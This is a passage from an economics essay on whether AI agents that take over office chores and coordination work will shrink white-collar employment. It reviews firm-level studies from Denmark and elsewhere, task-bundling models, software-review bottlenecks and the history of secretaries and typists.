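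AI also created work for people who didn't use it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot for work reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils who had used one.

### What the pay records show

Humlum and Vestergaard then asked whether AI users' pay and hours had changed more than other people's since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged them to use AI earned about 9 per cent more than comparable non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT, so the gap itself is not evidence that using AI raised their pay. By December 2024, there was no detectable effect on users' pay or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

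Comparing workplaces is more relevant to the argument from chores. Those that encouraged AI had not reduced total hours relative to those that didn't, and they hired and lost staff at the same rates as before. Again, the estimates exclude effects larger than 2 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers responded to AI by rearranging people's tasks rather than cutting labour.

This may be right, but the savings were so small that the study could hardly have detected any job cuts employers had made. If AI saves everyone 3 per cent of their hours, the formula (with $L = 0.6$ and $e = 0.5$) gives a fall in headcount of about 2 per cent. The expected difference between the two groups of workplaces is smaller still, probably about 1 per cent, because many people used chatbots without encouragement. The result is therefore evidence against claims that chatbots had already removed a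 large part of office employment by 2024, but much weaker evidence about what employers will do if agents save them 20 per cent of hours.

The strongest evidence for Humlum and Vestergaard's conclusion comes from workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI, trained them and provided a company chatbot. About 19 per cent of users there reported saving more than an hour on each day they used AI, but the researchers found no detectable effect on employment.

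Little of the benefit went to workers as pay. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent of users' productivity gains reached their earnings. The rest could have gone to customers, owners or an easier working day. The researchers had no company accounts after 2022, so they couldn't tell whether firms with AI had sold more, cut prices or made more profit, which are the middle steps of the formula.

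### A second Danish study finds fewer hires

By contrast, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer study of the same country, found that employment fell relative to trend at firms that adopted AI. It compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 in an official survey with firms in the same industries that reported no use. The study extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm departed from it. Relative to non-adopters, the adopters' employment was 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025.

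The firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. In occupations highly exposed to AI, the adopters' employment was about 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent below in other occupations. The entire gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose total employment was about 15 per cent below trend. Larger adopters moved some employment out of exposed occupations but kept their total headcount on trend. Wages didn't respond in either group.

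This comes closest to directly supporting the premise that employers use AI to employ fewer people, but there are reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. If the firms' sales had not changed, an 11 per cent smaller staff would mean that AI saved 11 per cent of their hours, nearly four times what chatbot users reported in late 2024. This isn't impossible, because AI improved a lot in 2025, but about half of the adopters in the survey said that AI had not been profitable so far. Some managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to save labour later. Others may have been cutting costs anyway and bought AI as part of the same plan. Bonin and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect, because the same strategy may determine both AI adoption and staffing.

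The method also depends on projecting growth from 2021 and 2022 almost three years ahead, and those years were unusual because firms were recovering from the pandemic. Bonin and colleagues' *Prompting Change* (2026), a June presentation of the same research, gave a gap of about 8 per cent over two years. The gap grew to about 14 per cent when they weighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters more closely. Its direction was the same each time, but its size is still very uncertain.

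The two Danish studies disagree even about the same period. Bonin and colleagues' gap had reached 6 per cent around the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop. Firm size may explain part of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard sampled workers, so large workplaces count for more in their results, and Bonin and colleagues found no fall in headcount at large firms. Differences between Humlum and Vestergaard's groups are also harder to see because their comparison group contained many AI users. About 41 per cent of workers had tried a chatbot for work even where the employer did nothing to promote it.

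It's a little surprising that small firms are the ones employing fewer people, since saved hours are hard to pool in a small team. One possible reason is that a small firm can decide against its next hire without reorganising anything. An owner who was about to advertise for a second bookkeeper may find that the first can now handle the work alone.

None of this has visibly reduced employment in Denmark as a whole. The adopters whose employment fell below its earlier trend employ too few people to affect the national figures. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, said the people these firms would have hired seem to have found jobs elsewhere. Finding other jobs may become harder as more firms adopt AI. Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts the share of Danish firms using AI at 59 per cent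 in September 2026, whereas Bonin and colleagues give 15 per cent for 2023.

### Firms that adopt AI and grow

Other studies find that employment holds steady or grows at firms with AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, link Ramp's payment data for 21,559 American firms to employment histories from online professional profiles, which include the salaried staff missing from *Payrolls to Prompts*. Over the two years after a firm started paying for AI, headcount was about 10 per cent higher at the firms that spent the most on it per employee, and not detectably different at the rest. The number of administrative staff also grew, although AI should have been taking over some of their work.

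Kharazian and colleagues compared firms that adopted AI with firms that adopted it later and went on to spend similar amounts. This removes some of the difference between ambitious and stagnant firms, but not differences in timing, because a firm that has just raised money or won a big contract may start buying AI and hiring in the same month. Adopters were already larger and growing faster before they adopted AI, and the gains were concentrated in the information sector.

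Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They used adoption rates at similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI, so that a European firm's own plans would have less effect on the results. AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent, with no fall in employment. If the same number of people each produced 4 per cent more, the firms must have found buyers for the extra output, which is how the productivity effect is supposed to work.

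In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) separate a firm-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks that firms need each type of worker to do. They infer from job advertisements which companies use AI, then look at those companies' foreign branches in a dataset covering 41 countries. Their results suggest modest gains in productivity and perhaps modest growth in total employment, mostly among senior staff.

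But studies that compare firms can miss jobs lost at competitors. For example, a town might have two bookkeeping firms, each with 100 clients and 100 staff, and a fixed number of businesses that need a bookkeeper. If one firm adopts AI, needs a fifth fewer hours per client, cuts its price and wins 40 of the other's clients, it will have 140 clients and need 112 staff. Its competitor will have 60 clients and need 60 staff. The firm with AI adds 12 jobs and its competitor cuts 40, so the town loses 28.

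## Why a job can survive the loss of its low-value tasks

In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a hopeful account of what happens when AI takes over nine-tenths of a job. In his account, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job", that tenth grows to fill the day, and each worker gets far more done. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position could instead have less legal work to do, and clients could need fewer of them.

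The fourth premise of the argument from chores is that the rest of the job still needs a person, and that occupations therefore shrink rather than vanish. Evidence can support one of these claims without the other, because a job can survive the loss of its chores whether the number of people who hold it falls, stays the same or grows.

### Tasks that multiply

The economist Michael Kremer introduced the idea of O-ring jobs, where one badly done task spoils the rest, in 1993. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. In their model, output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

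Suppose a job has four tasks, and the quality of each is the number of hours spent on it divided by ten. A worker who splits forty hours evenly produces

$$Y = 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1.$$

If a machine does two of the tasks at quality 1, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the other two. The quality of those two rises to 2, and output rises to $1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$. If the machine's quality is only 0.5, output is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2 \times 2 = 1$, the same as before the firm automated half the job.

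A simple exposure score would be 50 per cent in both cases. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores that add up tasks overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another like this. Workers' income can even rise, because their share of the work becomes more valuable as the machine gets better at its share.

The model also implies that firms may automate tasks in groups. With one machine of quality 1, the worker has 13.3 hours for each of the other three tasks, and output is 2.37. The first machine raises output by 1.37 and the second by another 1.63. If each machine costs the equivalent of 1.45 units of output, buying one loses money but buying two is profitable. Such a firm might buy no machines for years and then automate half a job at once.

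Chores don't fit the model neatly. A late expense claim doesn't spoil a negotiation, so the quality of chores shouldn't be multiplied with that of the core tasks, but chores do take time. If the worker spends eight hours a week on them, each of four core tasks gets eight hours and output is $0.8^4$, or 0.41. When AI takes over the chores, output rises to 1, so freeing a fifth of the week more than doubles what the worker produces.

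That result is hard to believe of most jobs because it assumes that every extra hour improves a task as much as the last one did. If quality instead rises with the square root of the time spent, two machines of quality 1 raise output to $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$ rather than 4. The firm would do just as well if the worker used the freed time to serve a second client at the old standard. If extra time improves quality even less, serving two clients is better, and a firm with a fixed number of clients needs half as many workers.

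Gans and Goldfarb's "focus mechanism" protects employment where more attention keeps improving the result and customers will pay for the improvement. That may be true of a merger negotiation, but more attention can't improve a payslip once it is correct.

### Weak and strong bundles

The O-ring example assumes that one person does all the work the machine doesn't do. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies when a firm would split the job instead. In the paper's model, a job has two tasks. AI can help a person who does both, or it can do one task by itself and leave the person with the other.

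The effect of automating a task depends on how much it costs to separate that task from the rest of the job. When the cost is low, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over the task, the job narrows, and the firm needs less labour if demand for its product is inelastic enough. When the cost is high, the job is a strong bundle, and AI makes the worker better at the job while the worker stays involved in all of it.

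Suppose a job has 30 hours of core work and 10 hours of chores a week. An agent can do the chores, but the employee has to brief it and check the results. If this takes two hours, the employee has 32 hours of work left, and four people can do what five did. If it takes ten hours, the firm saves no time.

Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk by Garicano, lists several reasons to keep tasks together in one job. Sometimes people have to synchronise their actions. Sometimes what a worker learns in one task helps with another. An employer may be able to judge only the combined result, so if two people shared the work, it would be unclear who was to blame for a failure. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* adds legal liability, where one person has to answer for everything.

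Radiology is Garicano's example of a strong bundle. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but the specialty is now among the best paid in medicine and is hiring record numbers. That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026) summarises a Financial Times article that classes contract and junior programming jobs as weak bundles, because these programmers mostly write code to someone else's specification.

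Even an expense claim can belong to a bundle. Autor and Thompson (2025) note in *Expertise* that no profession specialises in handling other people's receipts, and that travellers find the task hard to delegate because only they know why they spent the money. An agent that reads the traveller's calendar and email can often find this out, for example by working out that a dinner in Leeds was with a client. Much shit work may have stayed in professional jobs because explaining it to someone else took as long as doing it. For that work, an agent with access to the right records turns a fairly strong bundle into a weak one.

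A strong bundle of tasks protects the job, but the number of people who do it can still change. If AI lets each radiologist handle twice as many scans and the number of scans stays the same, hospitals will still need radiologists, but fewer of them.

### When only the difficult tasks remain

Autor and Thompson instead ask how many people can do the tasks that remain. They assume that every worker in an occupation must do all of its non-automated tasks, and that someone who can do a difficult task can also do any easier one, but not the reverse. If automation removes a job's easy tasks, the remaining tasks require more expertise on average, fewer people qualify, and those who do earn more. If it removes the difficult tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

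Their main example compares two groups of American clerks who lost routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
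| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | \$13.07 | \$18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | \$14.30 | \$12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by 31 per cent while their pay rose by 39 per cent. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell by 13 per cent.

Two occupations are weak evidence, since the growth of warehouses could explain much of the second row. Autor and Thompson therefore compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost or gained. They measured a task's expertise by the words in its description, counting a word as expert if it is rare and belongs to a predictable field. Losing relatively inexpert tasks was associated with higher pay and lower employment, and losing expert tasks was associated with the opposite. The change in the number of tasks had a separate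 effect, with occupations shrinking when they lost tasks and growing when they gained them.

For office chores, this supports both halves of the fourth premise. Chores are inexpert tasks by definition, so removing them should leave a smaller, better-paid occupation. But employment falls in this model because few people qualify, which makes the labour market tight, whereas the argument from chores predicts a slack one. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand is elastic enough to absorb the extra output, and they concede that saturated demand could also explain why accounting clerks declined, in which case there would be a surplus of workers.

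Automating low-value tasks probably has little effect on who qualifies for the professions. A lawyer still needs a law degree after AI takes over the formatting. The effect is larger in jobs that people could once enter by being good at the easier tasks.

### Concentrated and widespread exposure

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters how AI's effect is spread across a job. If two jobs each have five equal tasks, AI might do a fifth of every task in the first job, but all of one task and none of the others in the second. Average exposure is 20 per cent in both, but only the second worker can move to tasks that AI doesn't affect. Hampole and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's tasks, with software that files expense reports.

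The researchers used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built each firm's AI systems from the résumés, and used a language model to extract what those systems did. They then measured each task's exposure to AI by how closely the systems' functions resembled the tasks of the firm's other staff. When a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, the firm's later advertisements were 2 per cent less likely to list the related skills.

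A firm may automate a job because it can't find enough people to do it, or adopt AI because it is already growing, so changes in employment after adoption may not be due to AI. To isolate AI's effect, Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had traditionally hired. If those universities began to produce more AI specialists, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. They combined this measure with each occupation's average exposure to AI at other firms to predict which jobs the AI would affect.

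A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. The same rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5 per cent. An occupation one standard deviation above the average on both would therefore lose about 7 per cent of its share. Firms that adopted more AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, but still less than 2 per cent of their share of total employment.

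These are the best causal estimates of the mechanism, but they mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT. Those systems tended to do one thing, such as predicting demand or flagging fraud. An agent that sorts email, arranges meetings, fills in forms and drafts reports can do a much wider range of a worker's tasks. The argument from chores depends on AI having this range. Yet the more of someone's tasks AI can do, the fewer are left for them to spend the saved time on.

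Still, counting tasks can overstate how much of a job consists of chores. If AI takes over ten small chores and none of the three large core tasks, 10 of the job's 13 tasks are exposed, but the worker has plenty of valuable work to move to.

### Bottlenecks in software

Programming is an example of a process in which AI speeds up one part far more than the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the week of adoption might have been using AI privately.

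The latest tools together raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes to code, by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent. The contrast is sharper for agents that work alongside the developer, which increased lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

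Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a chain of production stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with further human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$, and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

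Here $\theta$ is how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and $\sigma$ is how easily that input can substitute for human effort. The paper's estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.25, which is low and makes $\rho$ equal to $-3$. With $\theta$ set at 0.5 for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent. An unlimited amount of code raises that output by only 26 per cent, because somebody still has to review the code.

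This is good evidence that companies still need people, but weaker evidence that they need as many. If each developer produces 30 per cent more, a company needs 23 per cent fewer developers to make the same number of releases. Users also didn't obviously want more software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, for which unmet demand may be larger. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers advise companies to start by making teams smaller. Companies can then move people to the stages that slow down the rest.

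Reviewing is one such stage, and one company's experience shows how it can fall behind. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The paper attributes at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, though the tools weren't assigned at random.

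The company's number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

Almost a third of the changes ended up with no human review, but the rate at which developers had to undo changes didn't rise. That counts against a sudden collapse in quality, although faults that take a year to surface wouldn't show up in this measure. The firm gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other firms may gain less. Still, the case shows that a firm can get past a human bottleneck either by having AI do the work or by deciding that less of that work is needed.

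*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and compared several measures of their use of AI in reviewing with how hard they found the volume of reviews. The results did not support the idea that AI reviewing removes the difficulty. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they already had too much to review.

In both software studies, and in the earlier study of GitHub Copilot, AI took over part of the core work. The argument that a job can survive the loss of its chores rests on people continuing to do that work.

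### Whose job survives

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a whole labour market in which firms decide how to divide tasks into jobs. It can therefore show what happens to a worker's assistant, which a model of one worker can't. A job's pay depends on its most expert task, so giving an expert easy tasks wastes expensive time. But giving those tasks to someone else requires that person to reconstruct what the expert already knows. Firms divide tasks between jobs to balance these two costs.

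Suppose a lawyer costs \$100 an hour and an assistant \$30, and a case needs ten hours of document sorting. The sorting would cost \$1,000 if the lawyer did it and \$560 if the assistant did: \$300 for the sorting itself, \$60 for two hours spent learning about the case, and \$200 for two hours of the lawyer's explanations. If the lawyer instead uses an AI agent that needs one hour of supervision, the sorting costs \$100 plus computing, and the assistant is no longer needed for it.

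The lawyer's bundle of tasks has proved strong because directing the agent takes knowledge of the case that only the lawyer has. Gans shows that this protection can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert workers who used to do the automated task. A study of lawyers alone would find that their job had survived and perhaps improved, but it would miss the job lost in another occupation or among the trainees who used to learn the trade by sorting documents.

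Firms can also redesign the jobs that survive, so the current workers may not keep them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital could ask its radiologists both to advise other doctors and to monitor the AI, or it could split these duties between a senior clinician and a monitoring specialist. Either way, the hospital still needs people, but a radiologist whose main strength was reading scans may not suit the new job.

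### Coordination as part of the bundle

Firms often keep tasks in one job because passing work between people is a nuisance. The next person needs an explanation, waits for missing information, or misunderstands what the last one did. Much glue work consists of dealing with such problems. If AI makes hand-offs easy, firms have one less reason to keep those tasks together.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds these hand-off costs into a model of work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or have AI do a chain of neighbouring steps and check only the last. For example, a data scientist might define a question, let AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, then check the draft and present the findings.

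Chains save checking time, but they fail more often. Suppose AI does two steps, each check takes 20 minutes, and AI starts again whenever a check finds a mistake. If AI gets each step right with probability $p$, the expected checking time is

$$\frac{40}{p} \text{ minutes for separate checks,} \qquad \frac{20}{p^2} \text{ minutes for one check at the end.}$$

At 40 per cent reliability, separate checks take 100 minutes and the chain takes 125. At 90 per cent, separate checks take 44 minutes and the chain takes 25. The chain becomes faster once reliability passes 50 per cent. A small improvement in AI around that point changes how the firm organises the work, even though a larger improvement elsewhere may not. What firms have done over the past few years could therefore be a poor guide to what they do next.

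A chain can even include a step that a person would do better alone, because stopping for the person would add a check. Nobody has to brief a colleague or ask about progress between the steps of a chain, so some glue work disappears, as it did on GitHub.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues found patterns consistent with the model in records of how people use Claude. The steps AI did tended to be adjacent in an occupation's workflow. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered. It was also more likely to do similar steps in occupations where it already did the neighbouring ones. However, the researchers had to use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, and few real jobs follow a fixed sequence.

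Office chores such as emails and forms are often scattered, which should slow their automation. But some follow one another, such as setting a meeting date, booking the train and filing the expense claim. An agent that does the first has most of the information it needs for the others.

In the short run, the model holds job descriptions fixed and AI only makes people faster. In the long run, firms can redesign jobs around the chains, and may hire one less-skilled person to oversee a block of work that several specialists used to share. Garicano warns in his talk that if the cost of coordination falls, AI can do more of the tasks in a bundle and leave only "shells of jobs", which pay less because more people can do them. On this account, automating glue work is riskier for the worker than automating shit work. Automating an analyst's expense claims only removes a chore, whereas automating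 the task of explaining the figures to the sales team may remove part of the reason why one person did both the analysis and the explaining.

### How long a bottleneck lasts

All of these protections end once AI can do every task well enough. The O-ring example shows how misleading the period before then can be. Suppose the machine is equally good at all four tasks and keeps improving. The firm can let it do three tasks while the worker spends all forty hours on the fourth, at quality 4, or it can dismiss the worker and let the machine do all four.

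| Machine's quality | Output with the worker | Output without | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's contribution grows ninefold as the machine improves from 1 to 3, and then falls to zero. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows why rising pay in a partly automated job does not prove that the job is safe. *The Last Ten Per Cent* makes the more cautious point that once full automation becomes credible, its effect on pay is hard to predict.

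Some core work may not be far from that stage, judging by the best AI agents' scores on tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers set them.

Some bottlenecks would constrain even a brilliant agent. Garicano gives three reasons why AI will struggle to hold authority in an organisation. People share private information only with those they trust, somebody has to pay when a decision harms a third party, and people who can't judge an outcome want to know that the process was fair. But laws, insurance and habits can change, and the software firm that let a third of its changes through without human review shows how quickly a company can decide that it doesn't need a person's approval.

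### Judging shit work and glue work separately

The claim that the rest of the job still needs a person is convincing when the automated tasks are a professional's shit work. Clients hire lawyers for legal advice, and automating the formatting doesn't make that advice less valuable. Whether the profession also shrinks depends on how valuable the freed hours are. Firms have a reason to keep their lawyers if closer attention to each case wins more cases, but they can manage with fewer if clients pay only for a correct result. People whose job consists mainly of chores benefit little either way, and Gans expects displacement in clerical work to be more direct.

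Glue work is harder to judge. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) estimated people's skills from their pay and career moves in a long-running American survey, then simulated how workers with different strengths would fare if language models automated the tasks most exposed to AI. In the simulation, office and administrative workers who were best at processing information left those jobs and took pay cuts. Those best at coordination and dealing with customers stayed and earned more, because these tasks now filled more of their day.

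This is a simulation that holds fixed the prices of what each occupation produces. It also relies on exposure ratings from 2023, which put information processing among the tasks most open to AI, but not coordination. If that remains true, glue work helps office jobs survive. But AI then saves far fewer hours than in the argument from chores, whose second premise holds only if AI does the coordinating as well. If AI does learn to coordinate, it will have much of the context that made the job hard to split, and it can already do a good deal of the analysis. The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension for glue work, but not for expense claims.

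The project manager in the earlier example spent 18 hours a week deciding which team's work came first and agreeing changes with the client. If agents took over everything else, including the chasing, that work would probably still need someone with the authority to decide. Two project managers would then have 36 hours of work between them, which is less than one full-time job. The occupation would survive at about half its size if the number of projects stayed the same. This assumes the remaining manager could decide as well as before without spending the week finding out from colleagues what was going wrong.

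## Jobs made up mostly of this work: typists, secretaries, coordinators and managers

Firms hire some people mainly to handle other people's administration or coordinate their work. If AI takes over those tasks, these employees have little other work to do, unlike a lawyer who no longer has to format documents. Offices went through a similar change when word processors, personal computers and email arrived, and official American statistics show how it affected typists and secretaries.

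### Typists and secretaries

The number of secretaries grew as computers spread through American industry in the 1970s. Leon (1982), in *Occupational winners and losers*, compared employment in 1972 and 1980 for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of secretaries rose from 2.95 million to 3.88 million, the largest gain of any occupation, and by 1980 about one American worker in 25 was a secretary. Clerical employment as a whole grew by 27 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all employment. But stenographers, who took dictation in shorthand, were among the ten occupations that lost the most jobs.

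Earlier office machines had also created clerical work. Typists and secretaries rose from less than 0.5 per cent of American employment in 1900 to 3 per cent in 1950, according to Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in an economics newsletter. Typewriters made written records cheaper to produce, but each machine needed an operator. The personal computer reversed the trend because nobody has to retype a digital document to correct it or carry it to a filing cabinet. Office and administrative support peaked at 12.7 per cent of American workers in 1980 and fell to 6.8 per cent by 2022.

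The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* counts 1.89 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2025, about half the 1980 figure. The newer count leaves out legal, medical and executive secretaries, so the real fall was smaller. Even without adjusting for this, the two counts imply an average decline of only 1.6 per cent a year, slow enough for many firms to manage by not replacing secretaries who left.

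The number of typists fell much faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* lists 241,000 jobs for word processors and typists in 2002. By 2025 there were 40,400, a fall of 83 per cent, or about 7.5 per cent a year. The bureau expects 26,500 by 2035. Much of the decline came more than twenty years after word processors entered offices. In the bureau's *Employed full time* series, the number of full-time typists fell by a third between 2000 and 2006.

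A typist had one main task, while a secretary also kept the diary, dealt with visitors and knew whom to call. Their different speeds of decline fit a longer pattern that Kellogg Insight describes. Researchers compared the text of patents since 1850 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. From 1910 onwards, occupations whose tasks closely resembled new technologies generally grew more slowly, but those with only a few such tasks grew faster. Secretaries were somewhere between these two groups. Computers first took over their retyping and filing, and later much of their diary-keeping.

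A 1986 report from the US National Academies, quoted in Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary*, found that computers had displaced few secretaries, and it predicted little change. It compared secretaries to nurses because both did varied tasks and worked closely with other people. The forecast looked sound at first. Manthorpe says that demand for administrative coordination even rose during the 1990s boom, before computers began to shrink the wider administrative workforce.

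### Where the secretaries' work went

A manager in a mid-century office sent a memo by dictating it to a secretary, who took it down in shorthand, typed it, made copies, distributed them and filed one. Computers eliminated some of these steps, such as making carbon copies, along with other chores like replacing a changed page in every printed manual in the building.

Other steps moved from secretaries to the people they worked for. Manthorpe's mother, a secretary, went on maternity leave in 1982 and returned to find that the bosses had started doing their own typing. Professionals now also arrange their own meetings and flights and file their own receipts. Manthorpe argues that other parts of the work survived under new names, such as human resources, business operations and compliance. If so, administrative employment has fallen less than the number of secretaries has.

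Later data also show the remaining jobs becoming broader. *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, by Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe, examined American advertisements for office support jobs in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When firms adopted new software, they asked for more skills and added tasks from more senior office roles to these jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of such technology reduced office support employment by about one percentage point and raised graduates' pay in those jobs by more than 3 per cent. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that the study, which covered more than eight million advertisements, also found faster job growth in the wider local economy.

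The economist Peter Sassone measured what it cost to move the chores to professionals. Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* says that Sassone originally set out in 1985 to find out whether office computers were worth the money. In twenty case studies of departments at five large American corporations, he recorded what people did and how much skill each task required. Managers and professionals were spending a surprising amount of time on work that more junior staff could have done. In one marketing department, senior staff spent more than a day a week preparing charts for presentations. At a large bank, corporate bankers spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

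Companies employed fewer secretaries for several reasons, according to Sassone's 1992 paper, but a major one was that computers let professionals do tasks that had once needed a secretary. Sassone estimated that a typical office could save more than 15 per cent of its payroll, or about \$7,400 per employee a year, by hiring more support staff and fewer professionals.

For example, suppose eight professionals earn \$100,000 each and spend a quarter of their time on support work. If two assistants on \$40,000 each took over the support work, six professionals could do the rest. The payroll would fall from \$800,000 to \$680,000, or by 15 per cent.

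Sassone's estimate of what offices could save may be too high. Explaining a task to an assistant takes time, and some professionals would fill their free hours with more meetings. Making a chart is also much easier now than in the late 1980s. Still, the study suggests how companies could have lost money by cutting secretaries without noticing the loss, because their accounts would show the salaries saved but not the hours that professionals lost to typing.

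### Does AI remove the chore or move it again?

Under Sassone's remedy, the firm in the example above still employs eight people, two of them as assistants. If an AI agent does the support work instead, the firm needs only the six professionals, so it cuts two professional jobs without adding any clerical ones. The argument from chores is in effect Sassone's proposal with software in place of the assistants.

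This works only if the agent takes the chore away from the professional. Suppose that an assistant paid \$30 an hour once spent 40 minutes booking a trip, after a manager paid \$90 an hour spent five minutes explaining it. The labour cost \$27.50. Booking websites let the firm do without the assistant, but the manager now spends half an hour on the booking, which costs \$45. If an agent needs only the five-minute explanation, the cost falls to \$7.50 plus computing. If the manager also has to spend 25 minutes checking the agent's work, the cost is \$45 plus computing, no less than with the website.

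Manthorpe expects supervision to become the new chore: "AI will turn everyone into an accidental manager." Trials of AI scribes for doctors partly support this, since checking and correcting the notes took up some of the time saved. But checking can take less time as agents become more reliable, whereas a booking website always needed someone to fill it in. The earlier wave of automation mostly gave professionals better tools for doing chores themselves, while an agent can do at least some of those chores for them.

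People may also want more administrative work when it costs less. When secretaries were plentiful, managers had them take detailed minutes. A 1996 report by Britain's Institute for Employment Studies, which Manthorpe quotes, noted that managers had begun to jot down a few bullet points instead. AI transcription has now brought detailed minutes back, which may be useful but saves no labour, because nobody was taking them. The 1996 report also found that secretaries were typing less than before but that employers expected better and more accurate documents.

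### White-collar work grew anyway

Clerical jobs declined during a long expansion of office work. In *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong*, published in January 2026, The Economist calculates that American employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs has more than doubled since the early 1980s, while real pay in those jobs has risen by about a third. In official counts, managers and professionals rose from 23 per cent of employed Americans in 1983 to 44 per cent in 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 71.3 million of them among 163.5 million workers. Changes in how statisticians classify jobs explain some but not most of that increase.

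Forked Lightning attributes the growth to an abundance of information. Employers used to pay people to record and retrieve information because it was scarce. Computers made it plentiful, and employers then needed analysts and managers to make sense of it. The Economist adds that cheaper computing made new activities such as online shopping and digital marketing profitable. It cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that entirely new occupations supplied about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2010.

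This history is the best evidence against the premise that automating office chores shrinks the white-collar workforce. But it is only partly reassuring, because computers moved many chores to professionals. In the example based on Sassone's study, a firm without assistants needs eight professionals to do the work of six. Some of the growth in professional employment since 1980 may therefore come from professionals doing what secretaries used to do. Nobody seems to have measured how much, but that growth could be reversed if agents take over the chores.

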